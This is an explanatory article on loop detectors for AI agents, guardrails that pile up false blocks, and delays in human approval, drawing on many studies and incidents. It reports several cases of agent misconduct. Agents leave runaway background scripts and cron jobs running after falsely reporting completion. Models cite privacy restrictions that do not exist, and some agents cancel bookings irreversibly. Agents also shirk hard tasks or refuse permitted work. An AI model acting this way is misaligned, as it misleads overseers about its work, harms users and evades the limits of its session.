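An agent makes progress when something relevant to its goal changes. For the auth.ts agent, that might be fewer failing tests, or an error message that rules out one explanation of the failure. Activity is easier to measure, but it doesn't reliably indicate progress. Without its database, the auth.ts agent can edit the file on every turn and fix nothing, while a healthy agent waiting for a long job may do almost nothing.

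Most detectors therefore look for repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let a_t be the tool call at step t, o_t the result, and κ a function that removes differences in formatting. The signature of the step is

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t).

A run loops if at least one step exactly repeats an earlier one. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time, so the last two searches added no information.

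This definition is useful for measuring loops but too strict for ending runs. Suppose two bugs together cause the three failures in auth.test.ts. The agent fixes one bug, reruns the tests and gets the same output. This run counts as a loop under the definition, although the code is closer to working. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examined agents carrying out investigations, found that for agents using Gemini-3-Flash, 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones contained repeated steps. Ending each run at its first repeated step could have stopped most of the successful runs.

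### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector looks for identical tool calls. After each call, software converts the tool's name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input, and counts how often that hash appears among the most recent calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the last 20 hashes and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. Their earlier safeguards reacted to repeated use of the same type of tool, so they couldn't distinguish reading one file many times from reading many files once each.

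The detector catches a cycle only if the cycle repeats enough times within the window. With a window of 20 calls and a threshold of three matching calls, a model that cycles through nine different calls triggers the detector on its 19th call. A cycle of ten never triggers it, because the window never holds more than two copies of any call.

Another kind of detector compares results, or the state of the project's files, and triggers when nothing has changed for k turns. It would catch the agent with the missing file, but if it tracked only files, it would miss the auth.ts agent, because every edit changes a file.

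If an agent makes five different edits to auth.ts and the tests fail with the same "connection refused" message each time, the edits are probably not addressing the cause. Counting repeated errors works better here than counting repeated actions. The rule has to match the error message alone, because the edits differ.

If a task has a measurable outcome, software can track the best score so far and end the run after k attempts without an improvement. Suppose an agent's first six attempts would leave 12, 9, 9, 9, 4 and 0 tests failing. With k = 2, the run ends after the fourth attempt with nine tests still failing, while with k = 3 it continues and all tests pass after the sixth. The right value of k depends on how long similar work usually stalls before improving. Many tasks, such as answering an open research question, have no score to track.

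### The rules in OpenHands, Gemini CLI and other agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent programs, mostly for coding, in versions from July 2026. It found no automatic detector for stuck agents in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and Pi deliberately leaves one out. Among the programs that have one, the thresholds and responses vary widely. The table's entries for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, come from OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, and those for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, come from OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*. The other entries come from *Harness Engineering*.

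| Program | What triggers the detector | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action and result 4 times; the same action ending in an error 3 times; 3 messages in a row without user input; two action-result pairs alternating for 6 cycles; repeated context-window errors | The software can halt the run or take corrective action |
| Gemini CLI | 5 identical tool calls; 10 identical chunks of text; a model's judgment, from turn 30 onward | The loop ends |
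| OpenClaw | The same call 3 times in a row, then 20 times | A note to the model at 3, the end of the turn at 20 |
| OpenCode | 3 identical calls in a row | The user decides whether to continue |
| Hermes | The same failing call 2 times, then 8 times | A warning at 2; a halt at 8, switched off by default |

How a detector defines a repeated action matters as much as its threshold. OpenHands ignores identifiers and usage statistics when it compares actions, but includes the "thought", the reasoning that accompanies each action. A model that repeats a command but writes new reasoning each time would presumably go undetected. OpenClaw compares only the tool's name and arguments, so it treats repeated successes and repeated failures alike.

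Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, checks for loops early in a run with hash comparisons, which take little compute, and uses a model only after 30 turns on a single prompt. It also has a limit of 100 turns. Accounts differ on what it does when it detects a loop. Barbaste and colleagues write that it aborts the loop after identical calls. According to comments in *loop_guard.rs* from koda_core, another agent project that copied the approach, the first detection only sends the model a message to step back, and the second ends the run. The two accounts may describe different versions.

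Rules that look for repeated text can wrongly flag legitimate output. In the forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for an internet address in binary, which contained a long run of zeros. The output stopped partway through the zeros, and a reply attributed this to the editor's repetition detector.

Some loops are so obvious that almost any stop rule would end them. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, the model GLM-5 running in OpenClaw made 137 identical calls and got the same error each time, that the action needed a target. OpenClaw's current rule would have blocked the twentieth call. An earlier version of OpenClaw's page describes a loop detector that was off by default, which may be why nothing stopped the calls. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code made 27 consecutive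 empty terminal calls near the end of a 179-step run.

A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken stop because it uses only a few extra tokens, but a warning works only if the model responds to it. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data whose model tended to repeat a tool call after the work was done. The software then told it to write a summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached a cap on calls. All 14 cases came from six sessions, so the 86% success rate is a rough estimate. The developers also tested two simulated models, one programmed to stop when warned and the other to ignore the warning. Both behaved as programmed, which confirms that the software delivers the message but doesn't show how real models respond.

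*CANDID* (2026) uses a rule to flag possible loops and a model to confirm them. It is meant for agents that operate a computer through the screen, where two clicks on the same button rarely have identical coordinates, so the rule looks for the same type of action within a set distance of the same point. When the rule flags a possible loop, the model must confirm that the next action would continue it. The model's prompt leaves out the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer. This should reduce wrong stops, but the model doesn't check for loops that the rule misses.

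### Three hard cases

An agent properly waiting for a two-hour job should continue, but an agent rewording the same failed search should stop, and so should two agents asking each other for clarification.

| Detector | Waiting for a two-hour job | Rewording a failed search | Two agents asking for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Stops it wrongly | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unchanged results or files | Stops it wrongly if the status text stays the same | Catches it only if the results are identical | Catches it if it tracks a shared file |
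| Same error k times | Correctly lets it run | Usually misses it, since an empty result is not an error | Misses it |
| Score that has stopped improving | Stops it wrongly | Catches it if there is a score | Catches it if there is a score for the joint task |

Suppose the waiting agent uses a shell command that pauses for five minutes and then prints "running". It will need 24 of these calls to cover the two-hour job. OpenHands reaches its limit of four identical pairs of calls and results after 20 minutes, if the accompanying reasoning is also the same. Gemini CLI reaches the fifth identical call at about the same time. OpenClaw blocks the twentieth call after 95 minutes, 25 minutes before the job would have finished. If the command also printed a percentage, the results would differ, so OpenHands would let the agent continue. OpenClaw would still block the twentieth call because it doesn't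 check results.

OpenClaw avoids part of this problem by exempting tools that are designed to wait or poll. Its earlier edition instead had a detector for polling that showed no change. The exemption keeps the guard from stopping an agent that is only waiting, but the guard will also miss an agent that polls a crashed job forever. A better tool would make a single call that returns when the job ends or a timeout expires. The agent would not need to poll repeatedly, which would save the tokens used by the other 23 calls.

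The failed search shows the opposite error. An agent looking for a report that isn't in the archive might try "March login outage", then "sign-in failure March", then "authentication incident spring". Each call is different, so none of the identical-call rules in the table of programs applies. If each query returns different irrelevant documents, comparing results doesn't help either. A check that uses a model to read the history could detect that the queries are all for the same thing, but Gemini CLI doesn't start this check until after turn 30. At the auth.ts agent's rate of spending, thirty turns cost about $3.70 in input, so the delay is affordable. OpenClaw handles one version of the problem. When a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, OpenClaw's guard counts calls by tool name alone, because changing the arguments couldn't make the call succeed.

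Two agents asking each other for clarification are harder to catch because each has its own history. One asks which region the report should cover, the other asks who will read it, and neither answers. If the software delivers each question as a user message, OpenHands examines only what came after the latest user message, and OpenClaw resets its count. Gemini CLI counts its thirty turns within a single prompt, so its count presumably restarts too. A detector has to cover both agents, for example by counting the messages since their shared document last changed. Counting messages this way would also interrupt two agents that discuss a document at length before writing it, unless the threshold is high.

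Rules based on surface repetition fail in all three cases, because they stop the agent that is only waiting and miss the stuck agents that vary their wording. A score tied to the goal handles varied wording better, but it doesn't distinguish waiting from being stuck, so the software needs a separate signal that a job is still running.

### An exchange that lasted nine days

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to produce this kind of exchange deliberately. They ran agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with email, a command line and a Discord account. The idea came from an accident in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The team later discovered that the agents had not been in an infinite loop, because a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to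 write more.

In the planned test, a person who did not own the agents made four attempts to cause a loop, using two agents called Ash and Flux:

1. The tester asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
2. The tester asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and also to monitor that file, so that checking would itself cause a change. Ash handed the job to two background scripts.
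3. The tester asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. The exchange ended by itself after about six minutes.
4. The tester told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still doing so at least nine days later.

The relay had used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing, which comes to 24 cents at $4 per million. Even at several times that price, the total would be far less than the nearly $500 that Albergotti lost in two weeks, so how many days a loop runs is a poor guide to its cost.

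It is also debatable whether Ash and Flux were stuck. During the relay they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a reusable skill. A detector that checked for new text or changed files would have found both. Nobody had asked for the protocol, but the tester had set no goal by which to judge it a waste. The agents were following the request, and the instruction to end each message with a question made the next message necessary. Without a goal to measure progress against, only a limit, or an owner who had to approve such requests, could reliably have ended the exchange.

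### Scripts that outlive the run

The two scripts from the second attempt are a different problem, because the agent loop ended normally. A model can start a script in the background with a shell command that returns at once. The model then reports that the work is done, which ends the agent loop, but the script keeps running.

Shapira and colleagues found that both scripts were infinite loops with no end condition, though Ash had reported "Setup Complete!" The tester then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

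Turn limits, token budgets and no-progress detectors monitor only the agent loop, so they would miss a script or scheduled job running outside it. A plain script uses processor time and disk space but no tokens. A scheduled job can cost more if it starts the agent again. During the relay, Flux set up a cron job (a scheduled task) to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. OpenClaw's earlier detector kept separate counts for each run when the software could identify the run, so that scheduled checks would not inherit old counts. This is sensible when the schedule is useful, but it also prevents the detector from accumulating evidence across runs that a schedule is useless.

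OpenClaw runs its built-in periodic check every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. At $4 per million tokens, a job on the same schedule that sent 10,000 tokens each time would cost $1.92 a day, or about $58 a month. Flux's job probably cost less, since scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study.

A developer can have the agent software track every process a run starts and kill them all when the run ends. That would also kill a legitimate two-hour job that is still running, so anything meant to continue needs an exception with its own expiry time. Scheduled jobs need an expiry time too, because killing the current processes doesn't cancel jobs set to start later.

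### How often agents repeat steps or stop too early

The best-known figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of systems built from several cooperating agents. Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure from 150 records of runs, with high agreement between the people who labeled them (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then published more than 1,600 labeled records from seven frameworks.

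Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that step repetition was the most common failure, at 15.7%. Unawareness of termination conditions, in which an agent doesn't recognize that it should stop, was third at 12.4%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives the same two percentages and adds 6.2% for premature termination. It presents them as rates in its own data, but the exact match suggests that all three come from the 2025 study.

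If so, the two failures to move on or stop total 28.1%, about four and a half times the share for stopping too early. That figure may include runs that would have ended on their own, since an agent can repeat a step twice and then finish. The people labeling the records could also see repetition more easily than work an agent never attempted.

Newer evidence also shows that repetition is common, but it doesn't include comparable percentages. In its own comparison of models, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* again found that step repetition was the most frequent failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead examined problems that developers reported. It classified 22.0% of them as orchestration and execution problems, which include failure to terminate, premature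 termination and faulty handoffs between agents. One AutoGen user reported that ending the receiving agent didn't end the program. A user of Flowise, another tool for building agents, reported that a chain of several agents stopped after the first. Both faults are in the software around the model, and a detector that looks for repeated calls wouldn't catch them.

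## How added guardrails can block nearly all work

An agent that never attempts its work leaves very little evidence, unlike one that repeats itself, which produces a long record and a bill. An unfinished task doesn't always mean the controls failed, because the agent may have been right to stop or unable to do the task at all.

### Why a task stays undone

Inaction, in which an agent leaves undone a task it could do properly, can look much like three other outcomes. In each of these runs, auth.ts is still broken at the end:

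| What happens in the run | What it is |
|---|---|
| A guardrail denies every edit, although the agent could have fixed the bug | Inaction |
| The user asks the agent to delete the failing tests so that the rest pass, and it refuses | A justified refusal |
| The agent edits the file freely, but its repairs are wrong | Lack of ability |
| The agent finds that the tests need a database nobody has started, and reports this | An honest report that the task can't be done as asked |

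A developer can tell whether an agent failed through inaction or lack of ability by repeating the run in a safe copy of the project with the guardrail switched off. If the tests then pass, the guardrail was the obstacle. Recognizing a justified refusal is harder because the developer must judge what the agent should have done.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests that judgment with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, makes acting wrong. The agent gets credit only if it acts in the first version and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification in the second. Halting silently halfway does not count. An agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly.

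Most tests of excessive refusal are less informative about agents because, as *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out, they grade the model's reply without checking whether the model carried out an authorized action.

An agent's own explanation can also be wrong. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models simulated business tools that returned empty or damaged data while signaling success. In 56.6% of 396 valid runs, the models treated the broken response as a real result, for example by reporting that a customer had no transactions. In 43.2% they reported that the lookup had failed, and in one run the model cited a restriction that did not exist. When Singh added a standard instruction to prioritize privacy and data security, the models invented restrictions in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%), nine of which concerned medical records.

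No rule in the experiment prohibited these lookups. The share is small, but an operator who reads "I cannot access this record due to privacy restrictions" will probably conclude that a guardrail is working and not look for a broken database connection.

### How rare false blocks add up

Suppose every action has to pass n independent checks, and each check wrongly blocks a share f of acceptable actions. One check lets an acceptable action through with probability 1 − f, and all n checks do so with probability (1 − f)^n. A task that needs k acceptable actions therefore passes untouched with probability

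P = (1 − f)^(nk).

With f = 1%, ten checks and thirty actions, a task has 300 opportunities for a false block, and P = 0.99^300, or about 5%. A developer who tested each check separately would find that it allowed 99% of acceptable actions, which sounds good enough to use.

| Checks on each action | Tasks of 30 actions with no false block, f = 1% | The same, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 97% |
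| 2 | 55% | 94% |
| 5 | 22% | 86% |
| 10 | 5% | 74% |
| 14 | 1.5% | 66% |

For 90% of these tasks to pass ten checks untouched, each check could wrongly block only about one acceptable action in 2,850.

Real checks overlap, so together they block fewer actions than they would if each blocked different ones. If all ten checks block exactly the same 1% of actions, they have the same effect as one check, and 74% of tasks pass. With no overlap at all, they block 10% of actions and 4% of tasks pass, only slightly worse than with independent checks. A developer can measure the combined effect without working out the overlap, by running ordinary tasks through the whole set of checks and counting the acceptable actions that at least one of them blocks.

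False blocks can also cluster in particular tasks. A check might block 1% of actions overall because it blocks every action in one task out of a hundred, such as any work on a file with "password" in its name. Ten such checks, if independent, would leave about 90% of tasks (0.99^10) untouched and completely block the other 10%.

An agent can try something else when an action is blocked, so the task doesn't have to end. In the example with ten independent checks, about 9.6% of acceptable actions are blocked by at least one check. If the agent has one alternative for each blocked action, and the alternative has the same independent chance of being blocked, both are blocked only 0.9% of the time. The share of tasks the agent can complete then rises from 5% to 76%, or to 97% with two alternatives.

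Retrying with an alternative works only when the alternative avoids whatever triggered the block. A rule that forbids all writing to disk would block every way of editing auth.ts. Retrying also carries a safety risk, because a model that looks for a way around false blocks may find a way around correct ones too.

A single guardrail can block most of an agent's harmless work if it suppresses actions indiscriminately. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes an attempt to make three open models safer by adjusting their internal activity in the direction associated with refusal. The adjustment mostly suppressed tool use in general. At the strongest setting that still left the output coherent, the models made 82% to 90% fewer harmless tool calls. Under all three methods in the study, whenever a model still used a tool on more than a tenth of prompts, at least half of its calls were unsafe.

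### A pitch-deck grader with fourteen rules

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organizes conferences for software founders. It also offers a free program that reads a startup's pitch deck (the slides a founder shows to investors) and gives it a letter grade. In June 2026, Lemkin described how he had broken the program by adding guardrails.

The program sometimes graded a deck wrongly, usually because it mistook a revenue projection or an estimate of market size for the company's current revenue. Over several months, Lemkin added a rule to the prompt after each error. Some rules barred the program from looking for figures in certain places, and one required it to return no data when in doubt. By the fourteenth rule, the program was rejecting almost any deck that contained both a current figure and a projection, as nearly every pitch deck does. The software stored "no data" as zero, which reduced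 all the other scores to zero and gave the founder an F.

Of the last 305 submissions, 88 failed outright. Of the 216 that went through, 53% received an F, so about two-thirds of all submissions ended with an F or no grade. Lemkin discarded almost all the rules and rebuilt the program from scratch.

His account doesn't support a particular limit on the number of guardrails, though he concludes that two are useful and fourteen may break a product. The fourteen rules didn't work independently, and one of them, combined with a programming error, might have caused most of the damage. That rule, to return no data in cases of doubt, turned every ambiguity into a missing value, which the software then treated as a score of zero. If the software had stored the value as missing, the founder could have received a message that the program couldn't find the current revenue.

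Lemkin also doesn't explain why the failing grades appeared when they did. He noticed them during his annual conference and says nobody had touched the program, although the rules had accumulated over months. The rules may have been distorting grades for some time before he noticed. He gives no failure rate from before the rules or after the rebuild, and some of the decks may have deserved an F.

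### Why rules accumulate

Lemkin describes how the rules were added, one for each wrong grade, but says less about why they were kept. The explanation that follows is an inference.

People usually add a rule after an error, but no similar event prompts them to remove one. An employee who deletes a rule is likely to be blamed if the old error returns, while nobody is blamed for keeping a rule that prevents useful work unnoticed. Unless somebody is responsible for reviewing the rules, the list will tend to grow, and after a year people may not remember which error a particular rule was for.

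Blocked work also leaves no incident report. For example, a rule might prevent one mistaken refund a month and wrongly block 1% of 30,000 acceptable actions. The refund would have appeared in the accounts, but the 300 false blocks appear only in a log that people may not read. Even with visible results, Lemkin at first assumed that people were uploading bad decks.

A developer can catch false blocks by keeping a set of ordinary tasks that the agent should complete and rerunning them whenever somebody adds a rule. For the pitch-deck program, twenty decks with known grades would probably have been enough, provided they mentioned both current and projected revenue. Rerunning the set without an old rule would show whether it was still needed.

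### More rules, less compliance

Lemkin's program seems to have followed its rules too strictly. Models can also fail to follow some rules as the list grows, and then adding a rule makes the others less effective.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. That result is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 repeat of the test, which reproduced the old results on three of the original models, but newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000.

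Arize sells software for monitoring agents, and its experiment hasn't been peer reviewed. The results suggest that the number of instructions is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models when each instruction is as simple as including a word. The test also produced false blocks. Claude Opus 4.7 returned refusal errors when the list happened to include combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", and the errors became more frequent as the list grew. Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary and retry many requests to finish the test.

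Harder rules cause trouble even in much smaller numbers. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers with code. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Once there were seven constraints, even GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, met them all less than half the time.

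Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, as the false-block formula assumes. If eight independent constraints each had a pass rate of 41%, all eight would hold in only 0.41^8, or 0.08%, of answers. The actual figure is about seventy times higher, presumably because the 41% averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard constraints. Successes are concentrated among strong models with easy constraints, so a calculation from the average rate alone gives too low a figure.

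When software rejects every answer that breaks a rule, an agent that often breaks rules gets little done. With Vasileva's eight constraints, such software would reject about 94% of answers. Taking the best of five attempts let the models handle only one or two more constraints. If every rule is necessary, the rejections are correct and the model isn't good enough for the job, but rules that exist only because of an old error that no longer matters block useful work.

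Realistic instructions are longer and more varied than these. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from agent applications, with an average of 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each, and found that performance generally declined as the length or the number of constraints increased. According to Kutomanov's survey *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model in that test completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

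Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to obey formatting rules while doing another task. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer and hardly fell for prohibitions. If agents respond the same way, an agent with an overloaded prompt might still obey the prohibitions but forget what it is supposed to do, though none of these studies tested that. A formatting rule also reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%, even though the rule didn't forbid any part of the task.

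### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent's standing rules usually go in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of model and agent program, with and without a file, on 300 repair tasks from well-known projects and 138 tasks from less familiar ones.

Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, which could be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. The agents had followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned the tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also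 ran more tests and read more files, which probably accounts for much of the extra cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on newer models' success rates. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the study had only 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had mostly failed through lack of ability, making programming mistakes that no extra information would have prevented.

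One project's file warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and this specific warning did seem to help. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 24% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

The two studies show that agents spend time and money following instructions that bring no measurable improvement. Neither study shows an agent refusing to work. The files mostly describe a project and its tools, so the studies provide little evidence of how often prohibitions wrongly block work.

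### Where strict guardrails are worth the cost

A guardrail can be justified even if most of the payments it blocks are legitimate. Someone can resend a blocked payment an hour later, but money paid to the wrong account may be gone for good.

Suppose clearing up a false block costs $5 of staff time, while a wrong payment loses $10,000. If p is the probability that a flagged payment is wrong, blocking it avoids an average loss of $10,000 × p and wastes an average of $5 × (1 − p). Blocking is worthwhile when p is above 5/10,005, or about one in 2,000. Delays can make false blocks much more expensive, for example when a late payment loses a contract, and the guardrail then has to be more accurate.

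Liu and colleagues found agents making irreversible mistakes that a strict check could have prevented. Some agents canceled a traveler's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They then explained the problem, but the traveler was left without a ticket. A guardrail that blocked any cancellation without a confirmed replacement would have kept the original booking in place.

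Even after his experience with the pitch decks, Lemkin wants strict guardrails on anything that could permanently lose money, such as a bank transfer. He would allow more freedom with recoverable mistakes, such as a duplicate payment reminder. If one of a task's thirty actions is a payment that needs ten checks, and the other 29 need one each, the task has 39 checks instead of the 300 it would have if every action needed ten. With f = 1%, the false-block formula predicts that about 68% of tasks would avoid a false block with 39 checks, compared with 5% with 300. A person could also approve the payment, although the agent might then have to wait.

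### Cautious agents at Cursor

Agents can avoid work even when no rule forbids it. In Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Cursor, the company behind the code editor, described its attempts to run large numbers of coding agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change it at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

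The lock acted as a guardrail because it delayed actions, so the slowdown was partly a control problem. Cursor then replaced it with a system that let every agent read the file without waiting and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems. A no-progress detector that looked for changed files would have missed the problem because the agents were still making changes.

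Cursor responded by dividing the roles. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents each completed an assigned task, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and that agents in the new system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor sells coding agents and published no controlled comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the new roles.

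Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 kept going longer. A nearly exhausted budget can also make an agent stop early. Cursor removed a separate role for quality control and resolving conflicts between the workers' changes, because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

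## Waiting for human approval

An agent that needs a person's permission may be ready to act but have to wait because the person is asleep, in a meeting or busy with earlier requests. Delay is the main drawback of this guardrail, since a person takes longer than an automated check to make each decision and can make only one at a time. Automated checks usually finish within seconds, and their main drawback is the false blocks that add up when many checks apply.

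Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when the agent asks before every file edit and shell command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". If the agent asks at 6 p.m. and the user returns at 9 a.m. the next day, the run waits 15 hours for a decision that might take ten seconds.

### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose 20 agents each ask for approval three times an hour, and one reviewer needs two minutes per request. Sixty requests arrive every hour and the reviewer clears 30. After four hours, 120 requests are waiting, so a new one waits four hours for review. By the end of an eight-hour day the backlog is 240 requests, which would take the reviewer a second full day to clear even if the agents asked for nothing more.

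These figures assume that the agents do other work while they wait, since 120 requests from 20 agents is six each. If every agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't exceed 20 requests. At 30 answers an hour, each agent gets one every 40 minutes. It works for 20 of those minutes and waits for the other 20, so the 20 agents do the work of ten. This delay is harder to notice than a backlog of 120 requests because the only symptom is that everything takes twice as long.

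Delays begin before the reviewer runs out of time, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly s minutes, the average wait before a review starts is

W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. With s = 2 and three requests an hour from each agent, the waits are as follows:

| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait |
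|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 24 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

A second reviewer would not be enough for the 20 agents, because two people can clear exactly the 60 requests an hour that the agents send, with no spare capacity. Reducing the number of requests works better. If each agent asked once an hour instead of three times, the total would fall to 20 an hour, and one reviewer could answer them after an average wait of two minutes. Cutting the review time from two minutes to one would also let a single reviewer clear only 60 requests an hour, and the reviews would be less careful.

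### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The formula assumes that requests are independent. A shared cause can make many agents ask at once, as happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, the workers fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

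Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. By the time of this one, the fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo later told a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist the whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. That is roughly one person for every 36 cars, which may be enough when requests for help are few and spread out. If 700 requests arrive together and each takes two minutes, 70 people need 20 minutes to clear them.

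During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopping in intersections to wait for human commands. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at six.

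The backlog also delayed people who were trying to report the problem. Waymo said the surge slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called that line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Those callers could have told Waymo which cars to move first. The order mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Answering the oldest request first doesn't help much if that car is stuck behind one whose request came later.

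The queue may not explain every stalled car. CBS News reports that mobile networks also failed and that cars lost contact with the company. A car without a connection couldn't have received an answer, however many people were on duty. Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests. None of these sources gives the number of confirmation requests or how often a worker told a car not to go. If the workers nearly always agreed with the car, the confirmations added delay and very little safety.

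Waymo set out to reduce the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and it promised better emergency planning and more training for emergency crews. Its listed steps did not include more remote staff. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help when a car really needs advice, but only if the car has a connection.

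### Approving almost everything

A reviewer can prevent a backlog by approving everything, but then the approvals provide no protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. It reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

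A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it considers the rate high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. It notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The comparison is suggestive, though a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does. A developer might reject a plan merely because another approach seems neater.

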